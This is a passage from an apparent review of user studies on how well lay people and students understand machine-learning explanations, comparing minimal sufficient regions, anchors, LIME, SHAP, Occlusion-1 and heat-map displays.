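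Researchers could easily write a question about the baseline. They could show people a heat map of a black cat, made with a black baseline, and ask whether the dark areas on the cat prove that the classifier ignored its fur. The correct answer is no, because black pixels always get a score of zero with that baseline. Someone who knows only that bright means important would probably answer yes.

Even an expert couldn't have answered questions about the total of the attributions from some of the displays. Chu and colleagues removed the signs from the attributions before colouring the faces, so pixels that raised the network's guess looked the same as pixels that lowered it. González and colleagues showed only the ten highest-ranked words, and Pafla and colleagues showed only 15.

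## Do non-experts read minimal regions correctly?

Someone who sees only the cat's ear from a photograph may recognise it, but this is a different ability from understanding that the model still answered "cat" when it received nothing else. Recognising the ear takes some experience of cats, and a person could do the same with any clear crop of the photograph, including one that leaves the model's score below the threshold. Understanding the claim doesn't require recognising anything. If the region were a handful of grey dots, a person could still repeat that the dots were enough for the model to answer "cat", and check it by running the model on them.

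Experiments that ask people to name what a region shows therefore test only the first ability. Other experiments come closer to testing the second by asking people to predict or judge the model's answers, but most of them mixed the minimal region with something else.

### Enough for the network, meaningless to people

Carter and colleagues say a classifier "overinterprets" when it finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. Their main example is the scattered pixels that were enough to keep their networks confident about small photographs. To find out how people interpreted such pixels, they showed four volunteers 100 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, ten from each of ten classes. The volunteers saw all the photographs with 5 per cent of the pixels visible, then 30 per cent, then 50. The visible pixels were always those the search had kept longest.

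| Pixels visible | Average human accuracy (guessing gives 10%) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |
| All | about 94%, from an earlier test |

Three networks classified the full test collection with 92 to 95 per cent accuracy from their own versions of the images, which kept only 5 per cent of the pixels. The volunteers probably beat guessing only because of colour, since a patch of blue suggests a plane, a ship or a bird. The 5 per cent images had about twice as many pixels as the average sufficient subset, which was roughly two dozen of the 1,024 pixels.

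Four people is a very small sample, but a gap of more than 70 points is hard to explain by an unlucky choice of volunteers. The volunteers saw no example pictures beforehand, so practice might have narrowed the gap. Some of the improvement from row to row may also come from seeing the same photographs again. Still, the volunteers recognised less when they saw less of a photograph, which fits badly with the belief, reported in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, that smaller sufficient subsets are easier to interpret because they contain less information.

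On larger photographs, a network needed an average of 9.1 per cent of the pixels to stay 90 per cent confident. Many of those pixels lay outside the object. The pixels for "pizza" traced the plate and the table behind it, those for "giant panda" included bamboo, and those for "traffic light" were sky.

Connected regions are a fairer test of human vision than isolated pixels. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, trained networks to classify a small grey photograph from its single most informative square. With squares of 12 by 12 pixels, about 14 per cent of the area, the networks were right about half the time. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum call the smallest sufficient squares "usually unrecognizable by humans", but they did not test this on people.

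Fonaryov and Lindenbaum blame the short list of classes. A network choosing between ten classes only needs a detail that the other nine lack, while a person looking at an unlabelled patch has to consider every object they know. In early trials with both cars and trucks on the list, the network often stopped recognising one of the two, apparently because a wheel fits both, so they switched to a list with fewer lookalikes. A reader therefore also needs to know the list of classes to restate a minimal region. A wheel may be enough for "car" when the alternatives are birds and frogs, but not when they include trucks. The short list can't explain the result with scattered pixels, though, because those volunteers chose from the same ten classes as the networks.

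A region can also be minimal for people. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021) describes an experiment by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped or blurred photographs until more than half of their participants could no longer name the object. The share of people who recognised the object fell by 71 percentage points between the smallest recognisable crop and the next one down, while computer-vision programs lost only 14 points on the same crops. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum's networks also had sharp drops, but at different places. For 3,492 of 5,000 photographs, making the square two pixels narrower at some size cut the network's confidence by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. So both people and networks can depend on a small detail, but a search that stops where the network fails will usually not stop where people fail.

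### Naming the object

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) reports much better recognition. Its method divides a photograph into connected shapes, such as the round face of a clock, and calculates a SHAP value for each. The study tested 43 people of varied backgrounds, some of whom knew machine learning. Each person saw 20 photographs, each masked except for the part that one of four methods ranked most important, next to that method's heat map. The question was "What is this object?", with four classes to choose from and a "Not sure" option. The classes came with a plain category in brackets, so nobody had to know that a schipperke is a dog.

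Participants named the object correctly 89.7 per cent of the time with MorphoSHAP, 91.7 per cent with Grad-CAM, and 85.6 and 81.6 per cent with two other methods based on SHAP. Each method revealed the same amount of a given photograph. With about 244 answers per method, the two-point difference between MorphoSHAP and Grad-CAM could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence that people can recognise objects from connected shapes. Some of the shapes may have been easy to recognise, since the method allows them to cover anything from less than 1 per cent to more than half of a photograph, and a large shape can show the whole object. But Prabhakaran and colleagues displayed the shape with the highest attribution without requiring that it keep the classifier's score up by itself, so the shapes weren't minimal sufficient regions.

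They call the task forward simulation, but the correct answer was the object in the photograph, regardless of the classifier's output. Someone who didn't know that a classifier was involved could have got every question right. A correct explanation can even score badly. For the classifier that outputs "wolf" whenever a photograph contains snow, a faithful region would show snow, and hardly anyone would look at it and say "wolf". A method that always outlined the animal would score better on this test but wouldn't reveal the fault.

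The second part of the study has a similar problem. Participants saw the whole photograph with its correct label and picked the clearest and most accurate of the four heat maps. They preferred MorphoSHAP in 60.1 per cent of cases and Grad-CAM in 15.2 per cent, although they had recognised about the same number of objects with each. Their instructions were to look for maps that highlighted the relevant pixels. With only the label to go by, most people would presumably take those to be the pixels of the object, so they might choose a neat outline over a map of what the classifier used.

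### Guessing and judging the model's answers

Two experiments showed lay people regions from extremal perturbation, a later version of Fong and Vedaldi's learned mask, and asked them about the model's answers instead of the object. In this method, the researcher fixes the size of the region in advance, for example at 20 per cent of the pixels, and the program looks for the region of that size that gives the highest class score. The score doesn't have to reach a threshold, so the region may be larger than necessary or too small.

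In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed 150 Mechanical Turk workers photographs that a classifier had mislabelled. The workers knew the correct label and had to guess the classifier's label from five options. The other four were random labels, so choosing at random would be right 20 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, workers who also saw explanations guessed correctly less often than those who didn't, 73 per cent of the time against 81 per cent. A stricter second experiment used the same photographs in both conditions and kept the two sets of workers apart. Workers with explanations were right 63 per cent of the time, and those without were right 73 per cent of the time.

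In the second experiment, the explanations clearly lowered accuracy, from 84 to 66 per cent, on photographs where the classifier had confused two things that look alike. Workers without explanations may have picked the option that most resembled something in the photograph, which works well when the other options are random, and the explanations may have drawn the other workers away from this strategy. Accuracy fell just as far, from 59 to 41 per cent, when the classifier had probably relied on the background, for example when it answered "shower curtain" for a bathroom that didn't have one. This fall is more surprising, because explanations are supposed to be good at exposing a reliance on the background. There were only 18 such photographs, but accuracy fell similarly in the first experiment.

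The workers saw five pictures on one page: three masks that kept 20, 40 and 50 per cent of the pixels, a Grad-CAM map and a SmoothGrad map. These results are evidence against showing all five together, and Shen and Huang acknowledge that the explanations may have interfered with one another. Nobody saw the masks alone, so we can't tell whether the masks helped, did harm or made no difference.

The page explained the masks in plain words. For the smallest one, workers read that the algorithm was allowed to see only 20 per cent of the image and had chosen the most important 20 per cent. That is closer to the literal meaning than most captions in these studies, but it leaves out whether the classifier still gave the same answer when given only that part. Even a worker who understood every word couldn't have concluded that the region was enough to produce that answer.

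Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested extremal perturbation separately in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*. They analysed answers from 320 people on Prolific, each of whom worked with only one kind of explanation. Participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and had to say whether the label was right. Half judged everyday photographs from ImageNet, and the other half judged dog breeds.

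| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Correct on everyday photographs | Correct on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

A program made the map in the fourth row without using the classifier. On everyday photographs, the differences between the three kinds of map could be due to chance. On dog breeds, people shown extremal perturbation maps did clearly worse than people shown no explanation.

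The classifier's label was wrong in two thirds of the photographs, partly because Nguyen and colleagues had altered many of them to fool it. Someone who always answered "wrong" would have scored about 67 per cent, more than any group scored on the dogs. People with explanations tended to accept the label more often, except those who saw the map made without the classifier. This lowers accuracy when most labels are wrong, but does much less harm in ordinary use. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest to match how often the classifier is normally right, people with maps judged everyday photographs roughly two to four points more accurately than people with only the confidence score. On the dogs, neither group did as well as a rule that accepts the label whenever the classifier is at least 50 per cent confident.

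Reading the region perfectly might not have helped participants much, because they could know that part of a photograph was enough for the classifier to answer "beagle" without knowing whether the dog was a beagle. Nguyen and colleagues also observe that the maps often marked a broad part of the dog's body without picking out a distinguishing feature. This resembles the problem with the foxes in Colin and colleagues' experiment.

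Nguyen and colleagues showed people a heat map that lacks most of what makes a minimal region a direct explanation. They followed the recommended settings for extremal perturbation, which add up four masks covering 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the pixels. A pixel is brightest if it belongs to all four. The viewer can't see where one mask ends and the next begins, or how the classifier scored any of them. The result looks like any other heat map, and people probably read it as one. The experiment therefore measures the effect of this blended map on one task, not how people would respond to a single region with a sentence saying what the model did with it.

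### Regions with their scores

Shitole and colleagues gave people the most complete picture of how regions affect a model's scores. Their graphs show up to three sufficient regions, with the scores of smaller versions below each. In one example, a classifier misclassified a seashore as a shopping cart because of a fence. The fence alone scored 52 per cent for "shopping cart", and 83 per cent together with its reflection in the water. A viewer can tell from this that the classifier used the reflection as further evidence.

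The first experiment had 60 participants, all engineering students, who began with a tutorial on image classification and heat maps. They may have known more than most lay readers. For each of ten photographs, they saw two versions with different parts hidden and chose the one they thought the classifier would score higher for its original answer. They answered first without an explanation and then with one. Neither version appeared in the graph, so students couldn't look up the scores, but they could click on a version to highlight the parts of the graph that shared patches with it.

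Students with the graphs got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for students with two kinds of heat map. Guessing would give 5. Students with the graphs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while students with heat maps were about equally confident either way. The graphs took longer to read.

This is the strongest evidence that people can learn something about a model from minimal regions. The task was about the model's behaviour, so nobody could solve it just by naming the bird in the picture. But besides the regions, the display showed the scores of many altered photographs, and the question was about two more, so students could do well by finding the closest match.

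A follow-up with 40 new students comes closest to testing the regions alone. Half saw the regions without the graph below but could still click to highlight overlaps. The other half saw the whole graph but couldn't click. Both groups scored significantly lower than the students with the full display. The students who couldn't click still did significantly better than those with heat maps. Shitole and colleagues report no such comparison for the students who saw only the regions, so it is unclear whether regions alone lead to better scores than a heat map. Those students did answer faster, and like the students with the full display, they were more confident when they were right.

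Even this group didn't have to explain what "enough" means. A student could succeed just by assuming that the marked patches are important and that the version showing more of them will score higher. The same assumption would mislead someone who was shown only the ear as a sufficient region for the cat photograph and had to say what happens when the ear is hidden. A test of that point would show people one sufficient region and ask whether the model would still give its answer without it. The correct response is that they can't tell. The pictures for such a test can be made quickly. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) describes a program that separates the sufficient parts of a photograph from the necessary ones in about six seconds, using only the classifier's outputs.

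### When a region makes no sense

A person who is told that two dozen scattered pixels were enough for the model to classify an image as "ship" may conclude that the explanation failed, because it was meant to make the model understandable and didn't. Or they may conclude that it succeeded in showing that the model can rely on evidence people don't use.

Carter and colleagues defend the second reading. They argue that a faithful method should show any nonsensical patterns a classifier depends on, and that a method biased towards patterns that look sensible to people could hide the problem. They have good evidence that the patterns matter. New networks could learn from such pixels alone. The subsets were also consistently smaller for photographs that networks got wrong than for those they got right. This is surprising because the networks were less confident about the photographs they got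 wrong, and a less confident network should need more pixels to reach the same threshold. Combining several networks gave larger subsets and better accuracy. Training networks with a random fifth of the pixels missing also gave larger subsets, and it improved accuracy on blurred or noisy photographs by about six points.

Showing that the pixels were enough does not show that the network used them. The search removes as many pixels as it can while keeping the network confident. On some of the larger photographs, it often removed the most salient pixels first, because the network stayed confident without them. The network may still use those pixels when they are present. The result also depends on the search method. For the same kinds of network, a second search program found equally valid subsets nearer the edges of the photographs. A nonsensical region may therefore be one of several, and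 a recognisable one might exist in the same photograph.

Neither reading is right for every region, and it matters whether people can tell what the region shows. Most people would recognise a plate and a table, and could see why a classifier that needs only these for "pizza" might go wrong with other round things on tables. They don't need to know how the search works, just as they didn't need to understand LIME to find "Posting" suspicious. The explanation is useful in that case because it looks wrong. Scattered dots are much less useful. They show that the model can answer "ship" without a visible ship, but not what it responds to or when it will fail.

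Readers can start to tell a strange model from a poor explanation by running the model on the region, preferably filling in the rest of the image in more than one way. The explanation is correct if the score holds, however odd the region looks, and wrong if the score drops. Few non-experts can run the model, so they would probably judge the explanation by whether the region looks sensible, as Pafla and colleagues noticed themselves doing with highlighted words. They would then dismiss the plate and the table as a faulty explanation and trust a tidy but unchecked outline of the pizza.

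## Do more directly defined explanations win when methods are compared?

Anchors are more like minimal regions than the other explanations that people have used side by side with LIME, because an anchor is a small set of features that is almost always enough for the model's answer. If a direct definition makes an explanation easier to use, people should predict a model's answers better with anchors than with LIME.

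### Anchors against LIME

When they introduced anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues compared them with LIME in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course, so none was a non-expert. One model predicted from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and another predicted whether a released prisoner would reoffend. Each student used LIME with one of these models and anchors with the other. The students looked at ten predictions without explanations, then at one explanation, then at a second. At each stage they predicted the model's answers for ten new people. They also predicted a third model's answers to questions about two photographs, choosing from five answers.

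The students were supposed to predict only when they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The accuracy figures leave out the "I don't know" answers.

| Task and explanations seen | Correct, LIME | Correct, anchors | Answered, LIME | Answered, anchors | Seconds, LIME | Seconds, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
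| Income, two | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Reoffending, one | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Reoffending, two | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% | 24.4 | 19.2 |
| First photograph | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second photograph | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

The students answered fewer questions with anchors, but they were rarely wrong and always faster. On the first photograph, students with LIME were slightly less accurate than students with no explanation, who got 61.5 per cent right. Afterwards, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and many said that applying a rule was easier than combining weights.

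Ribeiro and colleagues think the main reason is that people can see when an anchor applies. For the review "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight, and a reader might expect "not" to count as positive in "not good" as well. The anchor requires both "not" and "bad", so it clearly doesn't cover "not good".

They also ran the test with programs in place of people. A program that applied LIME's weights to every new case was right 66 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the data and the model, while one that used anchors was right at least 93 per cent of the time. The LIME program could match that accuracy if it skipped cases where the weights didn't point strongly enough to one answer, and neither method then covered clearly more cases. So the anchors' lead seems to come largely from skipping cases that the explanations don't cover.

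Students with LIME gave more correct answers in all six rows, as we can see by multiplying accuracy by the share of cases answered. For income after one explanation, they predicted roughly 61 per cent of all cases correctly, compared with 43 per cent for students with anchors. But they also got about 28 per cent wrong, while the students with anchors got none wrong. Which method did better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

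Anchors can also be long. The income model gave one man a 57 per cent chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and country. Almost any change would have reversed the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases, although people could still apply its weights too widely.

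### When people have to answer

*Evaluating Explainable AI* tested 32 undergraduates, who couldn't skip any cases. All had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, which the researchers required because the explanations involve probabilities. One model judged sentences from film reviews, and the other predicted income from the same census data that Ribeiro and colleagues used.

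The researchers compared LIME and anchors with three other kinds of explanation. A "prototype" explanation shows the most similar example that the model has stored, along with importance scores for some features. A "decision boundary" explanation shows step by step how to edit the input until the model's answer changes. The third kind combines these two with LIME and anchors.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the answers for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's answer and an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's answer for the edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

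The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose or fell once people had explanations. The first two columns group the predictions by data, and the last two group the same predictions by test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
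| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only LIME's gain on the income data and the prototype's gain in the counterfactual test are clear. Even these need some caution, because about one of the 20 comparisons would look clear by chance. Each figure also has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 13 points, so LIME's larger gain on the income data doesn't show that it beats anchors. But the large lead that Ribeiro and colleagues found for anchors does not appear here.

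The ban on skipping probably explains much of the difference. Ribeiro and colleagues' students could answer "I don't know". If they had guessed instead, and been right half the time on income and reoffending and a fifth of the time on the photographs, LIME would have led in four of the six rows and anchors in two, by a rough calculation from the study's results.

The two experiments differed in other ways too. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, the model was wrong in half of the cases, so people couldn't do well just by working out the true answer. Ribeiro and colleagues chose their cases at random. This may have made the task easier, but it should have helped students with LIME as much as those with anchors. Participants in the forward test had to remember what they had learned from 16 explanations, which some found difficult, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues' students had seen only one or two.

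In one item from the counterfactual test, a participant could understand the explanation correctly and still answer wrongly. The model had judged a review positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The edit replaced that word with "teary" and made two other changes, and the model judged the new version negative. The anchor doesn't cover reviews without "bittersweet", so even a participant who understood it had to guess. LIME was no better. It gave small weights to five words, which suggested that the edits wouldn't matter. Across all explanation types, only 7 of 13 responses were right.

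The researchers conclude that explanations need to distinguish what is sufficient for an answer from what is necessary for it, a distinction that also matters in the cat's ear example.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its answer. LIME averaged 4.8 on the reviews and 5.4 on income, while anchors averaged 3.9 and 5.0. The researchers found no evidence that people predicted better with explanations they had rated higher.

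### Which one do people like?

In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues showed 455 Mechanical Turk workers a model's answer with two explanations side by side and asked only which explanation was better. They collected 4,970 choices among six explanation methods. The models classified small photographs, tweets, recordings of spoken words and heartbeat traces.

For tweets, workers chose LIME in 70.4 per cent of the pairs that included it, SHAP in 59.9 per cent and anchors in 25.8 per cent. For photographs, they most often chose a method that shows similar pictures from the training data (89.6 per cent), followed by LIME (47.7 per cent), anchors (38.9 per cent) and SHAP (33.7 per cent).

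The public seems to prefer LIME to anchors for text, although most of Ribeiro and colleagues' students preferred anchors. Those students had just used both methods to make predictions and could tell which one made predicting easier. The Mechanical Turk workers had nothing to predict, so an anchor's clear limits were of little use to them.

The displays also differed. LIME coloured the words of the tweet and added probabilities, while the anchor was shown as only a word or two. For one tweet about cooking, which the model classed as positive, the anchor was "with". That word may well have been enough to produce the model's answer, but few people would call it a good reason. Jeyakumar and colleagues think LIME did well partly because its colours matched people's intuitions about the words. Such a match is a reason to like an explanation, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is correct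 or that people understood it. They warn that their results show which methods appeal to people without machine-learning knowledge, not which methods are superior.

### Rules and weights as text or graphics

An experiment can separate the effect of an explanation's type from the effect of its display by showing every type in the same formats. Delaunay (2024) did this in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, showing LIME, anchors and counterfactual explanations either as bars or as a bulleted list of sentences. Counterfactual explanations name changes that would have led to a different answer.

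The study included 280 people recruited on Prolific, all with at least a high-school education. Half saw a model that predicts the risk of reoffending, and half saw one that predicts obesity. For each model, 20 people saw each combination of explanation and format, and another 20 saw no explanations. Participants judged four cases, saw the model's prediction and its explanation, and picked from a list the features they thought the model had used. They could then revise their judgement.

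Delaunay compared the features people picked with those in the explanation. Precision is the share of the picked features that were in the explanation, and recall is the share of the explanation's features that people picked. For obesity, median precision was about 0.9 with anchors, above 0.5 with LIME, and about 0.3 with counterfactuals, which was no better than without an explanation. The kind of explanation clearly affected precision for both models, but recall only for obesity.

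Delaunay concludes that rules are the most effective way to explain how a model works, but the scoring may have favoured them. Someone who wrongly took an anchor as a complete list of the features the model used would have scored perfectly, while a more careful reader might have lost points for adding another feature that the model probably used. Delaunay points out, when discussing the low scores for counterfactuals, that a counterfactual isn't a complete list either.

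The experiment therefore shows that people can pick out the features named in a rule, but not that they understand what the rule claims. The rules were also more complicated than plain if-then sentences. For one person the model classed as obese, the display showed that a family history of obesity alone gave the prediction 50 per cent confidence. Adding an age between 23 and 26 raised this to 71 per cent, and then adding a lack of exercise raised it to 90 per cent.

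Whether explanations were text or graphics had no clear effect by itself on precision or recall. For the obesity model, people found more of the features with text when the explanations were LIME or anchors, but more with graphics when they were counterfactuals. Among people who had at first disagreed with the obesity model, those who saw graphics gained more confidence in their final judgement than those who saw text. There was no such difference for the reoffending model.

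How well people thought they understood the model was unrelated to their precision or recall. When Delaunay asked what was good or bad about the explanation, some people in the group without explanations didn't seem to notice that they hadn't been given one.

### Occlusion-1

Occlusion-1 is a feature attribution with a much plainer definition than LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients. It changes one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others alone, and reports how far the model's output moves:

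attribution of feature *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with feature *i* at its baseline)

For the cat photograph, Occlusion-1 gives the ear and the whiskers a score of 0 each and the fur 0.2. Anyone who can run the model can check each score with a single edit. If directness matters, people should therefore understand Occlusion-1 better than SHAP, which averages over many combinations of features.

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested this with QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of various cancers. They used its estimates for cancer of the stomach or oesophagus. The baseline was a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex who doesn't smoke and has no symptoms.

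One invented patient, Joyce Acorn, is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer puts her risk at 31.9 per cent. Occlusion-1 assigns 30.8 percentage points to difficulty swallowing, which means her estimated risk would be about 1.1 per cent without this symptom. Her age gets 28.7 points, indigestion 22.1, smoking 17.7 and loss of appetite 11.3. Her body-mass index gets −2.2 because it lowered the estimate slightly.

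Each number is easy to explain, but together they can mislead. They add up to about 108 points, more than three times her total risk, because each factor matters much more when the others are present. A reader who treats the bars as shares of the risk, or adds them up as Bin Rawshan and colleagues' students did, will misinterpret them. SHAP values do add up to the difference between her risk and the baseline patient's. Occlusion-1 is more direct for showing what would change if one feature were different, but not for showing how the risk divides among the features.

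#### What people said they understood

The participants were 94 members of the public, recruited on Prolific, and 69 medical students. Each person saw explanations for four patients, two from SHAP and two from Occlusion-1. The SHAP explanations were always bar charts. Half of the participants saw the Occlusion-1 explanations as bar charts too, and the other half saw them as sentences, for example about how much indigestion had increased the risk compared with no indigestion. After each patient, participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood the explanation.

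| Average self-rating | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

When the text and chart results were combined, both groups rated their understanding of Occlusion-1 higher than their understanding of SHAP. When Rago and colleagues analysed the formats separately, only the text version of Occlusion-1 was rated clearly higher than SHAP. The public's ratings for the two charts were practically equal, and their ratings for Occlusion-1 were clearly higher for the text than for the chart. This suggests that the public was responding to the sentences rather than to the simpler definition.

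The medical students' ratings fit that account less well. They rated the Occlusion-1 chart about as high as the text, and its lead over the SHAP chart was similar in size but too uncertain to rule out chance. With only 69 students, split between two comparisons, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of the simpler definition. Trust followed a different pattern. The public clearly trusted Occlusion-1 more than SHAP only when the explanations were text, and the medical students only when they were charts.

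#### What people could recognise

Rago and colleagues also tested whether people knew what the percentages meant. On a new page after each patient, participants chose the best description of a feature's percentage from four options:

- the change in the predicted risk when the feature goes back to its baseline value (right for Occlusion-1)
- a representative importance of the feature's value relative to the baseline, based on different combinations of the other features (right for SHAP)
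- the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature
- the average predicted risk for patients with that value

Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Rago and colleagues report the results as odds, which convert to roughly these percentages, with the range of uncertainty in brackets:

| | SHAP | Occlusion-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 32% (19–43) | 24% (9–38) |
| Medical students | 24% (11–47) | 39% (28–52) |

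The public did no better than chance at recognising either definition. The medical students did better than chance with Occlusion-1 but were still wrong more often than right. In a direct comparison, neither group was clearly better with Occlusion-1 than with SHAP.

These results are striking because the captions nearly contained the answers. On the page just before the question, the Occlusion-1 caption stated that a percentage shows how the predicted risk would change if the feature went back to its baseline value. Most participants could also identify the most important feature, with 72 per cent of the public and 86 per cent of the medical students right for at least three of the four patients. The figure for the public is slightly too high because Rago and colleagues had excluded five members of the public who were wrong every time. Many people could therefore find the longest bar but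 could not say what its length measured.

Rago and colleagues suggest there may have been a floor effect, where a test is so hard that nearly everyone does badly and any real difference is hidden. The options are abstract, and the wrong answer about a "portion" of the risk is a natural way to read a bar. Participants also switched between two explanation methods and may have mixed up the definitions. Someone might understand that Joyce's risk would fall to about 1 per cent if she could swallow normally, yet not recognise that idea in the right option. A question about her risk without the symptom would have tested the same understanding more concretely. But Rago and colleagues also point out that the descriptions were fairly simple, so the poor results are also a reason to doubt that people understand such explanations.

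Even the text version was ambiguous. According to it, difficulty swallowing increased Joyce's risk "by 30.793%", which meant 30.8 percentage points, from 1.1 to 31.9 per cent. A reader could reasonably take this as a relative increase, which would put the risk without the symptom at about 24 per cent. None of the four options would have revealed this mistake.

#### The missing version

Rago and colleagues didn't show anyone SHAP as text because they couldn't find a short wording that was both faithful to SHAP and easy to follow, and they thought a simplified one would be unfair to the method. That difficulty is a sign that SHAP is less direct. But without a text version of SHAP, the comparison between Occlusion-1 text and the SHAP chart changes both the definition and the format. If people simply like sentences, SHAP might have scored just as well as text. Delaunay did put LIME's weights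 into sentences, so attributions can be written as text, even if the text leaves out how the method arrived at the numbers.

### Content, format and task

The two charts in Rago and colleagues' experiment come closest to isolating the effect of content, since both show bars for the same patients, but their captions also differed. The SHAP caption described the percentages as "an indicative importance only", which gives readers little to restate. SHAP still did about as well with the public as the Occlusion-1 chart. In Delaunay's experiment, where every explanation came in the same formats, content had a much larger effect, but the scoring could reward people for taking a sufficient rule as a complete list.

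Format has a clearer effect on how people feel about an explanation than on what they learn from it. Members of the public felt they understood Occlusion-1 better when it was presented in sentences, and some of Delaunay's participants were more confident when shown graphics. Neither experiment shows that one format generally leads to better comprehension.

The task can change which method wins. On the same census data, anchors looked far more accurate when students could skip uncertain cases, but lost that lead when participants had to answer every time. Anchors do seem better at showing people when a conclusion doesn't apply, but the evidence comes from students of machine learning. In experiments with the general public, people preferred LIME to anchors for tweets, identified the features in rules more accurately than those in weights, and couldn't reliably recognise the definition of even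 the simplest attribution.

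## Can better displays, wording or conversation correct misreadings?

Most participants in Rago and colleagues' experiment couldn't recognise a definition they had read one page earlier, although members of the public felt they understood more when they saw sentences instead of a chart. Researchers have tried to help readers by redrawing explanations, adding context and letting people ask questions. Any of these might help people read an explanation, but only a few studies have tested whether they also stop people from drawing conclusions it doesn't support.

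### What a plain heat map leaves out

A correct set of integrated-gradients attributions can still produce a misleading picture. A plain map gives the pixel with the largest attribution full brightness and dims the others in proportion. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, found that a few pixels have such large attributions that nearly all the others look black. In images of about a million pixels, it took roughly 150,000 to account for 80 per cent of the total attribution, but a plain map showed only about 500.

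For a photograph that a network labelled "fireboat", the top 500 pixels held 7.7 per cent of the total attribution. A map of those pixels showed the water jets on the left, but not the ones on the right or the boat. Many viewers would probably conclude that the network had ignored the boat. Completeness is a guarantee about all the pixels together, so it is little help to a viewer who sees only 500 of them.

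The main fix is to cap the largest attributions. In the fireboat photograph, the brightest pixel has about 25 times the attribution of the faintest pixel needed to show 75 per cent of the total, so the faint pixel gets a brightness of about 10, which looks black. If all pixels in the top 1 per cent get full brightness, the ratio falls to 5 and the faint pixel gets about 50, which people can see, but viewers can no longer tell the top pixels apart.

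Sundararajan and colleagues also fill small holes in the map, remove stray dots and outline the important regions so that the photograph stays visible. They recommend labelling every map with the class, its score and the meaning of the colours. But too much tidying can hide what the network responds to, such as a speckled texture.

Five ophthalmologists compared some of these changes. They graded photographs of retinas for eye disease, then chose which of two maps better supported their assessment. They preferred both plain maps and outlines to capped maps by about two to one. Compared with capped maps, plain maps more often missed features the doctors considered important, but less often marked features they considered irrelevant.

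These preferences are from medical experts, so they don't show what a lay reader would understand. They may not even show which map is more informative. For one retina, the capped map highlighted a notch in the picture that isn't a sign of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to use the notch because certain cameras had taken more pictures of certain types of case. A doctor who rejected a map for marking the notch would discard useful evidence about the network.

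### Redrawing and annotating the bars

SHAP values add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, and two popular charts show this sum. A waterfall plot starts at the average and places the values as bars end to end until they reach the prediction. A force plot groups the positive bars on one side of the prediction and the negative bars on the other. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, compared both with ordinary bar charts in two experiments with 546 participants. Participants took a quiz on which features most affected a predicted house price, in which direction, and how the contributions add up. Showing the sum did not seem to help, as people did equally well with waterfall plots and bar charts, and seemed to do worse with force plots, whatever their skills and experience.

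Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021) found in *Visual, textual or hybrid* that lay users preferred visual explanations, even though they often misread them. A designer who asked these users which display they liked would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

In *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) kept the SHAP values but changed how they were presented. Participants advised a fictional customer, Marianne, about the price a model had set for her car insurance. A card for each feature showed how much that feature had raised or lowered the price.

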